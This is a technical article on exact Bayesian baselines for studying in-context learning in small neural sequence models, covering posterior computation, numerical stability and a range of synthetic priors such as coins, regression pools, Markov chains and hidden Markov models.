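# Exact Bayesian baselines for studying in-context learning in neural sequence models

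## What an exact Bayesian baseline is

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt its predictions to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced the term along with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras et al., 2022) illustrates the ability with a model that receives "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog". The two examples are enough to set the task, which is translating French into English.

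The French example has at least two explanations. The model may have worked out a new task from the examples, or the examples may only have indicated which task from training to carry out. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that covers both. Deciding between them requires knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders mostly do not know for commercial language models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on disclosure, found companies most opaque about their training data, their training compute and what happens after deployment. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Even full disclosure would be of limited help, because web text does not record the tasks and intentions behind each document.

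Many researchers have therefore trained small networks on data they generate themselves. Garg and colleagues trained a network on inputs that each listed some points in 20 dimensions and the values of a random linear function at those points. Training used 32 million random functions. Because they chose the training distribution, they could calculate that a network that memorised those functions and reused the closest one would have an error of around 0.2. The trained network had an error below 0.001 when given 40 examples, so memorised functions cannot account for its performance.

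An exact Bayesian baseline is the best possible predictor for a fully specified random process. It is calculated from Bayes' rule without sampling error and gives a reference probability for every context the process can produce.

### The two-step process

For each training sequence, the experimenter first draws a hidden cause, called the latent, and then draws a series of examples that depend on it. The latent, which many papers call the task, might be the bias of a coin or the weights of a linear function. The network sees only the examples.

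Write $z$ for the latent, $D$ for the examples in the context, $x$ for a new input and $y$ for the output to predict. (A coin has no inputs, so $x$ drops out.) The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws latents. The likelihood $p(D \mid z)$ is the probability of the observed examples if the latent is $z$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over latents after conditioning on the examples:

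$$p(z \mid D) = \frac{p(z)\,p(D \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,p(D \mid z')}$$

The posterior predictive distribution is the prediction for the next output, averaged over latents with their posterior weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid D)$$

For a continuous latent, the sums become integrals. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, point out that for most priors the posterior predictive distribution has no known closed form, so statisticians use random sampling or other approximations. An exact baseline therefore needs either a finite set of latents, so that the sums can be computed directly (with some numerical precautions when the set is large), or a prior that gives a closed-form posterior predictive distribution.

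### One coin, two priors

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the two biases are equally likely. The first three flips are heads, heads, tails. This sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the bias 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under the bias 0.2. Since the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are 4 to 1 for the bias 0.8, so it has posterior weight 0.8 and the bias 0.2 has weight 0.2. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

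If we change only the prior, so that the bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the posterior predictive probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. For heads, heads, tails, this gives 3/5, or 0.60. This differs from the earlier prediction for the same data, so a prediction carries information about the prior used to make it.

| Flips so far | Bias 0.2 or 0.8 | Uniform prior | Observed frequency |
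|---|---|---|---|
| one head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| head, tail | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| head, head, tail | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| three heads | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the predictions from estimating the bias as the share of heads and treating that estimate as the truth. After a single head, this method predicts heads with certainty. The Bayesian predictors average over the biases that remain possible, and both stay well short of certainty.

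Some contexts distinguish the two priors much better than others. After one head, their predictions are almost equal, and after a head and a tail they are identical. After ten heads in a row, the predictions differ clearly, because the two-bias prediction can never exceed 0.8.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small two-layer transformer on each of these two priors and tested both on the same sequences, all from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on the two-bias prior had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other. The difference between the two Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, and each figure has a standard error of 0.015 bits. Within the precision of the test, having the right prior was as much of an advantage for the networks as for the Bayesian predictors.

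### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Under either prior, the order of the flips doesn't affect the probability of the sequence. With the two biases, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads each have probability 0.08. A sequence with this property is called exchangeable. Exchangeable flips are generally not independent. Under the two-bias prior, one head raises the probability of another from 0.50 to 0.68, because it is evidence about the bias. The flips are independent only given the bias. De Finetti's theorem establishes the converse, that every infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one produced by drawing a latent from some prior and then drawing the observations independently given that latent. De Finetti's first proof, from 1929, covered only variables with two values, such as coin flips, according to *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction,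 and Rank Tests* (2020); later versions are far more general. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the prior is unique and that it need not describe any physical event. For example, an urn has one fixed composition that nobody drew at random, but a person who regards the order of the draws as uninformative still predicts as if the composition had been drawn from a prior.

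The theorem implies that a network with exchangeable predictions behaves as if it had a prior, even if nobody built one in. Its predictions on contexts of every length would determine that prior completely, but its predictions for sequences of up to $n$ flips determine only the first $n$ moments of the bias (its mean, its mean square and so on), which different priors can share.

### Why training leads towards the baseline

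The training data reflect the posterior, so the network doesn't need to be given Bayes' rule or the latent behind any sequence. In 10,000 training sequences from the two-bias process, 5,000 for each bias, an average of 640 from the first group and 160 from the second begin with heads, heads, tails. Of those 800 sequences, 512 + 32 = 544 continue with heads, a fraction of 0.68. This matches the prediction from Bayes' rule because the sequences with this opening contain the two biases in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe such training data as "Bayes-filtered".

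The loss function turns these frequencies into a target. Cross-entropy training charges the network $-\log q(y \mid c)$, where $q$ is the network's predictive distribution, $c$ is the context (together with the new input, if there is one) and $y$ is the output that actually followed. On fresh sequences the expected loss is

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c,y}\left[-\log q(y \mid c)\right]$$

Take the average in two stages, first over the outputs that follow a given context and then over contexts. Among all sequences that share the context $c$, the next output follows the posterior predictive distribution $p(y \mid c)$, as in the count above. Hence

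$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log q(y \mid c)\right]$$

Next, split the logarithm by writing $-\log q = -\log p + \log (p/q)$:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log p(y \mid c)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}\right]$$

The first term is the baseline's expected loss, which does not depend on the network's weights. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the baseline to the network, the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when outcomes follow $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Lowering the loss on fresh sequences therefore means lowering the divergence from the posterior predictive distribution, and the baseline is the unique optimum on contexts that can occur.

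In the coin example, after heads, heads, tails, the baseline predicts 0.68, with an expected loss of 0.904 bits under the two-bias process. A network that predicts 0.60 there has an expected loss of 0.924 bits. The difference of 0.020 bits is the KL divergence, and it is the only incentive training gives the network to correct a fairly visible error.

Ortega and colleagues gave this argument for sequences. Müller and colleagues proved it for prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), transformers trained on datasets sampled from a prior so that they output the posterior predictive distribution in one pass. Some regression studies, including that of Garg and colleagues, train with squared error instead. The loss splits in a similar way, but the optimum is only the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, so training does not determine the distribution's shape.

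### What has to hold

The derivation identifies the optimum but does not guarantee that a network reaches it. To reach it, the network needs enough training data for the average loss over training sequences to approach the expected loss. It also needs enough capacity for some setting of its weights to produce the posterior predictive distribution, and the optimiser has to find that setting. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) calls the last two conditions realizability and convergence.

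A predictor's capacity depends on its memory as well as its size. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory of earlier observations cannot in general match the Bayesian one, however flexible it is otherwise. In the coin example, the right prediction depends on the earlier flips, which a memoryless predictor cannot access.

No real training run meets the conditions perfectly. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) therefore treats a trained network as only an approximation to the posterior predictive distribution, and estimates the network's effective prior from sequences it generates. The approximation can also be worse on rare contexts, because the KL term weights each context by its probability, so errors on rare ones add almost nothing to the loss. For example, the two-bias process almost never produces a sequence of 256 flips with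 roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, as a fair coin would. Bayes' rule still defines a prediction for such a sequence, but training does very little to make the network match it.

### The maximum-likelihood view

Textbooks usually describe training differently, as a search for the weights that make a fixed dataset most probable. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trace this maximum-likelihood view to a time when researchers made many training passes over small datasets. They argue that it fits poorly now that large models are often trained on each piece of data only once, and training is limited by computing power rather than data.

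Both views use the same loss function but differ on what the ideal result is. In a fixed file of coin sequences, most long contexts occur only once, so a flexible enough network could minimise its loss on them by assigning probability one to whichever flip came next in the file. That strategy would incur an enormous loss on new sequences, where the optimum is the posterior predictive distribution. The argument of Müller, Hollmann and Hutter seems right for the synthetic experiments, where the experimenter can generate unlimited new sequences. For language models it is more of an analogy, since nobody has specified the process that generates the text.

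However, new sequences can come from a fixed set of latents. If an experimenter picks eight coins in advance and generates every sequence by flipping one of them, the correct prior covers only those eight coins, not the wider distribution they were drawn from.

### Which behaviour the prior already predicts

A baseline lets us check whether the prior already predicts a network's behaviour or whether the behaviour must come from the architecture or the training. Without one, two networks that behave alike for different reasons can be hard to tell apart. For example, if a network trained on the two-bias coin sees only heads, the correct probability of another head is 0.79 after three heads and hardly changes after that. A network whose prediction levels off in this way is doing exactly what the prior implies, but an observer without the baseline might conclude that it has stopped learning from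 its context.

In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues report a network whose prediction also stayed the same as heads were added to a context containing only heads. They had trained it on coins with biases from 0.01 to 0.99, and under that prior the correct prediction rises from about 0.66 after one head to about 0.91 after ten. The network's prediction did not rise because it was a transformer that ignores the order of its inputs and combines them by weighted averages. The average of ten identical inputs is the same as the average of one, so the prediction could not depend on the number of heads.

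## Computing the posterior over a finite set of latents

The correct predictions for that last coin come from a sum over 99 possible biases, from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. The same method works for any process whose latents a computer can enumerate. Müller and colleagues mostly chose finite priors for this reason in their 2024 paper, and their priors over functions are a good example.

### Three priors over functions

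Each latent in these priors is a function, and within each prior every parameter setting is equally likely. For every training sequence, the experimenters drew one function and a set of inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The output at each input was the function's value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Contexts had between 1 and 100 examples.

| Prior | Function | Parameter values | Number of settings |
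|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | $\Delta y$ if $x < \Delta x$, otherwise $\Delta y + h$ | $\Delta y$ from −1 to 1 and $h$ from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.02 | 10,201 for each position $\Delta x$ |
| Sines | $0.2\sin(3\pi x + \Delta x)$ | $\Delta x$ from 0 to $2\pi$, in steps of $2\pi/100$ | 101 |
| Sloped lines | $mx + \Delta y$ | $m$ and $\Delta y$ from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.02 | 101 × 101 = 10,201 |

The step prior also needs a list of positions. With 101 of them, for instance, it would have 1,030,301 latents.

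In the sine prior, the offsets 0 and $2\pi$ give the same curve, so the 101 offsets produce only 100 different functions, one of which has twice the prior probability of the others. The paper is also inconsistent about the frequency. Its equation gives a wavelength of 2/3, but a figure caption gives the training curves a wavelength of 3 and the test curve "a wavelength of 2". Since the text gives the test curve as $\sin(2\pi x)$, the 2 and 3 are probably the multiples of $\pi$ in the two formulas. In the released code package, *pfns 0.4.2*, Muller, Feurer and colleagues (2025) identify discrete_bayes.ipynb as the notebook that reproduces the main experiments, so a replication should take the frequency from it.

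One experiment uses a "uniform mixture" of sines and lines, which could mean either that the two classes are equally probable or that all the functions are. In the first case, each sine is 101 times as probable as each line. In the second, the sines together have less than 1% of the prior probability. The prior odds of a sine versus a line therefore differ by a factor of 101, and when the true function is a sine, it takes about five examples to make up that difference. The baseline has to use the prior that generated the training data.

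### The algorithm

A function with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, so only the $K$ functions in the prior, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, contribute to the prediction. The integral over latents therefore reduces to a sum of their predictions, each multiplied by its posterior weight $w_k = p(z_k \mid D)$.

The weights come from a running score for each latent:

1. List the latents and set each one's score to its log prior, $s_k = \log p(z_k)$.
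2. For each example $(x_i, y_i)$ in the context, add its log-likelihood $\log p(y_i \mid x_i, z_k)$ to every score.
3. Normalise the scores into posterior weights, $w_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.
4. For a new input $x$, average the latents' predictions $p(y \mid x, z_k)$ with these weights.

With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood of one example is

$$\log p(y_i \mid x_i, z_k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y_i - f_k(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

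where $f_k$ is the function that belongs to $z_k$. Logarithms here are natural, so the units are nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). For $\sigma = 0.1$, the first term is 1.38 and the second is −50 times the squared error. The first term is the same for every latent and cancels in step 3, but it would have to stay if the noise level varied between latents. The probability of the inputs cancels too, because their distribution doesn't depend on the function.

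Take three horizontal lines at heights 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with equal prior probabilities, and suppose the first two outputs are 0.12 and 0.18. Leaving out the terms that cancel, the scores are:

| Height of line | Score after 0.12 | Score after 0.18 | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.72 | −2.34 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.34 | 0.47 |

The mean prediction for the next output is 0.14, which is not the height of any of the lines. The full prediction is a mixture of three normal distributions. Its standard deviation is 0.117, a little more than that of the noise, because the height is still uncertain.

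### Cost and updating

Computing the posterior requires one log-likelihood for each latent on each example. For the sloped lines and a context of 100 examples, this is about 1.02 million log-likelihoods, which an ordinary computer can calculate in a fraction of a second. Each prediction then needs one more pass over the latents.

Comparing the baseline with a network usually requires a prediction at every context length. Feder and Urbanke, for example, compute the posterior predictive distribution for every number of observed tokens. With 100 examples, recomputing the scores from scratch at each length would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 log-likelihoods per latent. Keeping the scores from one length to the next reduces this to 100, because each new example adds only one term to each score.

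At each position, the loop has to compute the prediction before it updates the posterior, because otherwise the prediction would use the answer it is supposed to predict. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), the regression posterior at position $t$ uses squared errors only up to position $t-1$, and every latent has weight $1/K$ at the first position.

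For some processes, the computation can be reduced further. Yan and colleagues also train transformers on rolls of biased six-sided dice, where the likelihood of each die depends only on how often each face has come up. Six counts can then replace the whole context, and the computation per prediction no longer grows with the length of the context.

The number of latents is the harder limit. A grid with 101 values per parameter has 10,201 points for two parameters, but would need about $10^{40}$ points for the 20-dimensional linear functions that Garg and colleagues used. Spaces this large call for a posterior with a closed form. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses one to compute exact answers for combinatorially large sets of hypotheses.

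### Numerical traps

Suppose a function misses 100 outputs by 1 each. The squared errors contribute −5,000 to its log-likelihood, and the constant terms bring the total to −4,862. The likelihood is $e^{-4862}$, which rounds to zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. An exponential rounds to zero when its exponent is below about −744 in double precision (64-bit), −103 in single precision (32-bit) and −16.6 in half precision (16-bit) (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019, *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*). Sixteen misses of size 1 are therefore enough to make the likelihood round to zero in double precision, and three are enough in single precision. If every function in the prior fits this badly, as can happen with data from outside the prior, all the likelihoods round to zero and normalising them means dividing zero by zero.

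The standard remedy is to subtract the largest score, $a = \max_k s_k$, before taking exponentials:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k - a}}{\sum_j e^{s_j - a}}, \qquad \log \sum_k e^{s_k} = a + \log \sum_k e^{s_k - a}$$

Subtracting the largest score turns −5,000, −5,002 and −5,010 into 0, −2 and −10, which give weights of 0.881, 0.119 and 0.00004. The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so any term that still rounds to zero is negligible beside it. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the shift loses essentially no accuracy. They also recommend dividing by the sum, as above, rather than using the common shortcut $\exp(s_k - \log\sum_j e^{s_j})$, which gave larger errors in their tests.

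Likelihoods can also overflow, because the outputs are continuous and their probability densities can exceed 1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the true function's log-likelihood for 100 examples averages 88.4, and a likelihood overflows single precision when its log exceeds 88.7. A program that multiplies the densities directly in single precision would fail on about half of all 100-example contexts, even though the data match the prior.

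Short examples can hide these problems. A coin example in *Think Bayes, Second Edition* multiplies the likelihoods of 250 flips (140 heads and 110 tails) and normalises once at the end. The largest possible log-likelihood for these data is −171, so the likelihood can be represented in double precision but underflows in single precision. At the same share of heads, it would also underflow in double precision after about 1,100 flips.

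Normalising after every example avoids the division by zero, but a latent whose weight has rounded to zero stays at zero even if later examples favour it. Log scores avoid this problem because a latent's score can always rise again relative to the others. The scores should be in double precision, because half-precision numbers near 5,000 are 4 apart, and an error of 4 in a score changes the posterior odds by a factor of about 55.

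Some likelihoods are exactly zero. In another task from Yan and colleagues, each latent is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of ten bracket pairs, and the brackets in the context must follow that string in order. One wrong bracket rules a string out, so its score should be $-\infty$. If every score is $-\infty$, the context is impossible under the prior and no posterior exists. A program should report this rather than return a number.

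### Grid spacing and noise

If the training functions came from a grid, the sum over that grid is exact at any spacing. The spacing only affects how soon the data can tell neighbouring latents apart. When $f$ is the true function, its expected advantage in log-likelihood over another function $g$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{2\sigma^2}$$

per example. Two lines with the same slope and heights 0.02 apart differ by 0.02 nats per example, or 2 nats after 100 examples, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1. Even the longest training contexts therefore leave some doubt between neighbours. With noise of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a single example would provide the same 2 nats.

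A grid can also approximate a continuous latent, with the sum approximating the integral. This works well as long as the posterior is wide compared with the grid spacing. For example, if the latent is the height of a horizontal line, drawn from a continuous range, the posterior standard deviation after $n$ examples is about $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. This equals the spacing of 0.02 at 25 examples and is half of it at 100, where the approximation is still good. After 2,500 examples the standard deviation is 0.002, and the grid's prediction settles on the nearest available height, which can be wrong by up to 0.01. The resulting loss is at most 0.005 nats per example, but it persists however many examples are added, whereas the loss from uncertainty about a continuous height has by then fallen to 0.0002. The simplest test is to halve the spacing and see whether the predictions change at the longest context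 of interest.

The endpoints of the grid also affect the prediction. After 100 heads in a row, the 99-point coin grid gives a probability of 0.984 for another head, compared with 0.990 for the uniform prior. The grid's prediction can never exceed 0.99, however many more heads are observed.

Latents can be unevenly spaced. Aswadi and colleagues draw $M$ latents at random from a continuous prior, once, and then generate all the training sequences from those $M$. The exact baseline for a network trained on these sequences is the sum over the $M$ latents. Aswadi and colleagues also compare the network with the posterior under the original continuous prior, which gives different predictions unless $M$ is large enough for the draws to cover the relevant region well.

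### Checking the baseline

An error in the baseline looks just like an error in the network, so the baseline needs its own tests, some of which are exact. Shuffling the context should leave the posterior unchanged if the examples are exchangeable. The log predictive probabilities of the successive outputs should sum to $\log \sum_k e^{s_k}$, where $s_k$ are the final scores, provided the scores started at the log prior and kept their constant terms. The second test catches many mistakes in the order of predicting and updating.

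The average log loss is a broader test. On data from the prior, no predictor can have a lower expected loss than the baseline, although a predictor can have a lower loss on individual sequences. If a trained network's average loss is lower than the baseline's by clearly more than sampling error, the baseline, the data generator or the scoring contains a mistake.

It makes sense to run this test before training any network, using altered versions of the baseline as rivals. Suppose the baseline assumes noise of 0.11 when the generator uses 0.10. Once the context has identified the function, a rival with the right noise level scores 0.0085 nats better per output. If both predictors are scored on the same 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0012 nats, so even this small mistake is easy to detect.

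The expected loss also has a lower limit, which is the expected loss of a predictor that is given the latent. This limit is −0.88 nats per output for the function priors (negative because densities can exceed 1) and 0.72 bits per flip for the coin with biases 0.2 and 0.8. If a baseline for that coin updated on each flip before predicting it, it would give the first flip a probability of 0.68 whichever way it landed, and its loss would be 0.56 bits. A loss below the limit is a clear sign that the answer has leaked into the context.

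The baseline's probabilities should also be calibrated on data from the prior, so that events with a predicted probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. For continuous outputs, the central 90% of the predictive distribution should contain about 90% of the outcomes. But calibration alone is a weak test. For the two-bias coin, a predictor that ignores the context and always gives heads a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all flips are heads. The problem is visible only in the predictor's higher loss.

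The experimenter can test the posterior weights in the same way, since they know which latent generated each sequence. Across many simulated contexts, latents with a posterior weight near 0.2 should be the true one about 20% of the time.

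## Choosing a synthetic prior

An experimenter can invent any prior, but only some priors have an exact baseline. Müller and colleagues could sum over their step functions, sines and lines because a computer can list them. Other families have a closed-form posterior, or a recursion that covers an enormous number of latents in a few hundred steps. The choice also depends on the research question, because different families can be used to test different things.

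### Regression vectors

Linear regression makes it easy to compare a finite prior with a continuous one. The latent is a weight vector $w$, and each output is $y = w^\top x$ plus normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) draw a pool of $M$ vectors once from a standard normal distribution and generate every training sequence from that pool. Most of their experiments use 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25.

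For the pool, the posterior mean is an average of the $M$ vectors, weighted by how well each one fits the examples. If $S_i$ is the sum of the squared errors that $w_i$ makes on the context, the estimate is

$$\hat w_{\text{pool}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/(2\sigma^2)}\, w_i}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator. If the prior is instead the whole standard normal distribution, the posterior is also normal, and its mean is the ridge regression estimate

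$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the outputs. The posterior covariance is $\sigma^2 (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$.

Suppose the problem is one-dimensional, the pool is {−1, 1}, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context holds a single example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The squared error is 0.25 for the weight 1 and 2.25 for the weight −1. Dividing by $-2\sigma^2 = -0.5$ gives log-likelihoods of −0.5 and −4.5 (without the shared constant), so the odds are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the weight 1. The posterior weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the estimate is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964. Under the standard normal prior, the estimate is 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

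Both priors have mean 0 and variance 1, so the difference in their estimates comes entirely from their shape. Under the pool, an output of 0.5 must be a noisy 1 or a very noisy −1. Under the normal prior, it could also be an accurate reading of a small weight, and the estimate shrinks towards zero. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use "memorising predictor" for the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the pool, and "generalising predictor" for the one whose prior is the distribution the pool is drawn from.

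Mixtures of linear regressions have the same posterior formula as the pool. In *Transformers Can Optimally Learn Regression Mixture Models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) use 5 to 30 vectors in 20 dimensions and test whether a trained network predicts with the posterior mean or with the single vector that has the smallest squared error, which they call the "argmin" rule. In the example above, argmin would return 1 instead of 0.964. With a noise variance of 1, their networks' predictions were closest to the posterior mean. The test needs short contexts because the two rules agree once the posterior is concentrated on one vector.

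### Urns and Markov chains

In the urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues, the latent is the share of each of $m$ types of ball in an urn, and the context is a series of draws with replacement. The prior is a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of shares equally likely. After $n$ draws, $n_a$ of them of type $a$, the probability that the next ball is of type $a$ is

$$\frac{n_a + 1}{n + m}$$

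With two types, this is the formula for the coin with a uniform prior. For a finite pool of urns, the posterior weight of each urn is proportional to the product of its shares, each raised to the power of the corresponding count. In both cases the counts are a sufficient statistic, so the posterior depends on nothing else in the context. Urns therefore test whether a network counts correctly and how it smooths its counts, but not whether it can find the relevant part of a context.

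Markov chains add that requirement. In a first-order chain, the next symbol depends on the current one, and the latent is a matrix with one row of probabilities for each current symbol. In a chain of order $k$, there is a row for every combination of the last $k$ symbols. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, draw each row independently from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_b$. Each row then behaves like a separate urn. If $N_u(b)$ is the number of times symbol $b$ has followed the combination $u$, the prediction after $u$ is

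$$p(b \mid u, D) = \frac{N_u(b) + \alpha_b}{\sum_c \left(N_u(c) + \alpha_c\right)}$$

Whether the count formula is exact depends on how the first symbol is drawn. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), the generator draws it from the chain's stationary distribution, meaning its long-run frequencies, which makes the formula only approximately optimal. Take two symbols, A and B, with a uniform prior on each row. After a first A, the count formula gives A and B equal probability because no transition has occurred yet. But a first A is evidence that the chain spends much of its time at A, which raises the probability of another A to 0.59. The count formula therefore loses 0.024 bits at this position. The error becomes negligible in long contexts, but an experimenter who looked only at the second symbol could mistake the error for a property of the network. D'Angelo and colleagues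 draw the opening symbols uniformly, which makes the formula exact.

### Variable-order chains

In a variable-order Markov chain, unlike a fixed-order one, the number of earlier symbols that affect the next one depends on what those symbols are, as it seems to in language. The latent variable in *Transformers Learn Variable-order Markov Chains in-Context* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) consists of a tree, which specifies how many earlier symbols to use, and a next-symbol distribution for each leaf. Sampling a tree starts at the root, which corresponds to no memory. Each node stops with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise branches into one child for every symbol, which extends the memory by one step. Branching ends at a maximum depth $D$, and each leaf receives a distribution from a Dirichlet prior.

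With three symbols and a maximum depth of 5, as in their main experiment, there are about $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ possible trees. Context-tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm from 1995, sums over all of them exactly and needs at most 364 nodes to do so. For each ending $s$ of the context, let $p^e_s$ be the probability that a single Dirichlet-distributed row gives to the symbols observed after $s$. At the maximum depth, set $p^w_s = p^e_s$. Then work back towards the root with

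$$p^w_s = \lambda\, p^e_s + (1-\lambda) \prod_{q} p^w_{qs}$$

where $qs$ is the ending $s$ with the symbol $q$ added in front. The recursion works because each symbol in the sequence belongs to exactly one branch. The likelihood is then a product over branches, and the sum over all the trees below a node is the product of the sums for its children. The value at the root is the exact probability of the whole sequence under the prior, a theorem that Zhou and colleagues take from *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020). The prediction for a symbol is the root value with that symbol added, divided by the root value without it.

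As an example, take two symbols, a maximum depth of 1, $\lambda = 1/2$ and uniform Dirichlet priors. The sequence starts with A and continues B, A, B, A. Under a chain without memory, these last four symbols have probability 1/30. B follows A twice and A follows B twice, and under a chain with one step of memory each of these pairs of transitions has probability 1/3, so the four symbols have probability 1/9. The posterior weight of the chain with memory is therefore 0.77. The probability that the next symbol is B is 0.75 under the chain with memory and 0.50 under the chain without, and the posterior-weighted average is 0.69.

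Zhou and colleagues prove that the prediction is always a weighted average of the count predictions for each memory length from 0 to $D$. The weights are harder to compute than the count predictions because they depend on how well every branch has predicted so far. In their experiments, single-layer transformers did little better than counting single symbols, while transformers with two or more layers followed the exact baseline fairly closely.

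Priors can be much broader than this, but the ideal prediction soon becomes impossible to compute exactly. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) also trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated computer programs. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all programs that gives shorter ones more weight, and no computer can calculate it. They used an upper bound on the ideal loss instead. A program that produces the output contributes at least its own prior probability to the mixture, so the ideal loss cannot exceed the negative logarithm of that probability. All their networks had a lower loss than this bound, but how far they were from the optimum is unknown. For binary variable-order chains, by contrast, they could use context-tree weighting as the baseline, and their largest transformers matched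 it.

### Hidden states and random mappings

In all the families so far, the unknown quantity stays fixed for the whole sequence. A hidden Markov model adds one that changes. A hidden state moves according to a transition matrix $T$, and each state produces a visible symbol according to an emission matrix $E$. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses 5 states and 5 symbols, with new matrices for every sequence. A header at the start of the sequence gives the network both matrices, so the posterior covers only the current state. Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ after $t$ symbols. The forward algorithm first moves the probabilities forward by one step and then weights them by the evidence from the new symbol $o_t$:

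$$m_t(s) = \sum_{r} b_{t-1}(r)\, T(s \mid r), \qquad b_t(s) = \frac{m_t(s)\, E(o_t \mid s)}{\sum_{r} m_t(r)\, E(o_t \mid r)}$$

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each update takes about 30 multiplications. Without the header, an exact posterior over the matrices would have to account for every possible path of hidden states, and a sequence of 20 symbols has about $10^{14}$ such paths.

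The experiment also draws a new distribution for the starting state, but the header does not include it. A fair baseline should therefore start with the average of these distributions, which is uniform. Starting with the actual distribution would give the baseline information that the network lacks.

The same paper uses random one-to-one mappings to rule out memorisation. Each latent pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, which allows $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, mappings, and training uses only 100,000 of them. Inputs never repeat within a sequence, so after $k-1$ pairs the correct prediction is uniform over the $20-k+1$ unused outputs, and its uncertainty is $\log_2(20-k+1)$ bits. By this formula, the first pair removes only 0.07 bits, and the drop reaches a full bit only when the number of unused outputs falls from two to one, although the paper states that the uncertainty falls by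 one bit with each pair.

This task gives strong evidence against memorisation but is a fairly weak test of Bayesian weighting. Every mapping is either impossible or exactly as probable as the other possible mappings, so a network can succeed by tracking which outputs are still available.

| Family | Latent or hidden quantity | What the posterior needs | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of regression vectors | One of $M$ vectors | A squared-error total for each vector | Whether the network uses a finite prior |
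| Regression, normal prior | Any weight vector | $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ | Averaging over a continuous latent |
| Urns | Shares of each type | A count for each type | Counting and smoothing |
| Markov chains, independent rows | Transition matrix | Transition counts | Finding the relevant part of the context |
| Variable-order chains | Tree and leaf distributions | Counts for every ending up to length $D$ | Inferring structure and probabilities together |
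| Hidden Markov model, known matrices | Current hidden state | The previous distribution over states | Tracking something that changes |
| Random one-to-one mappings | A mapping | The outputs already used | Inference about latents never seen in training |
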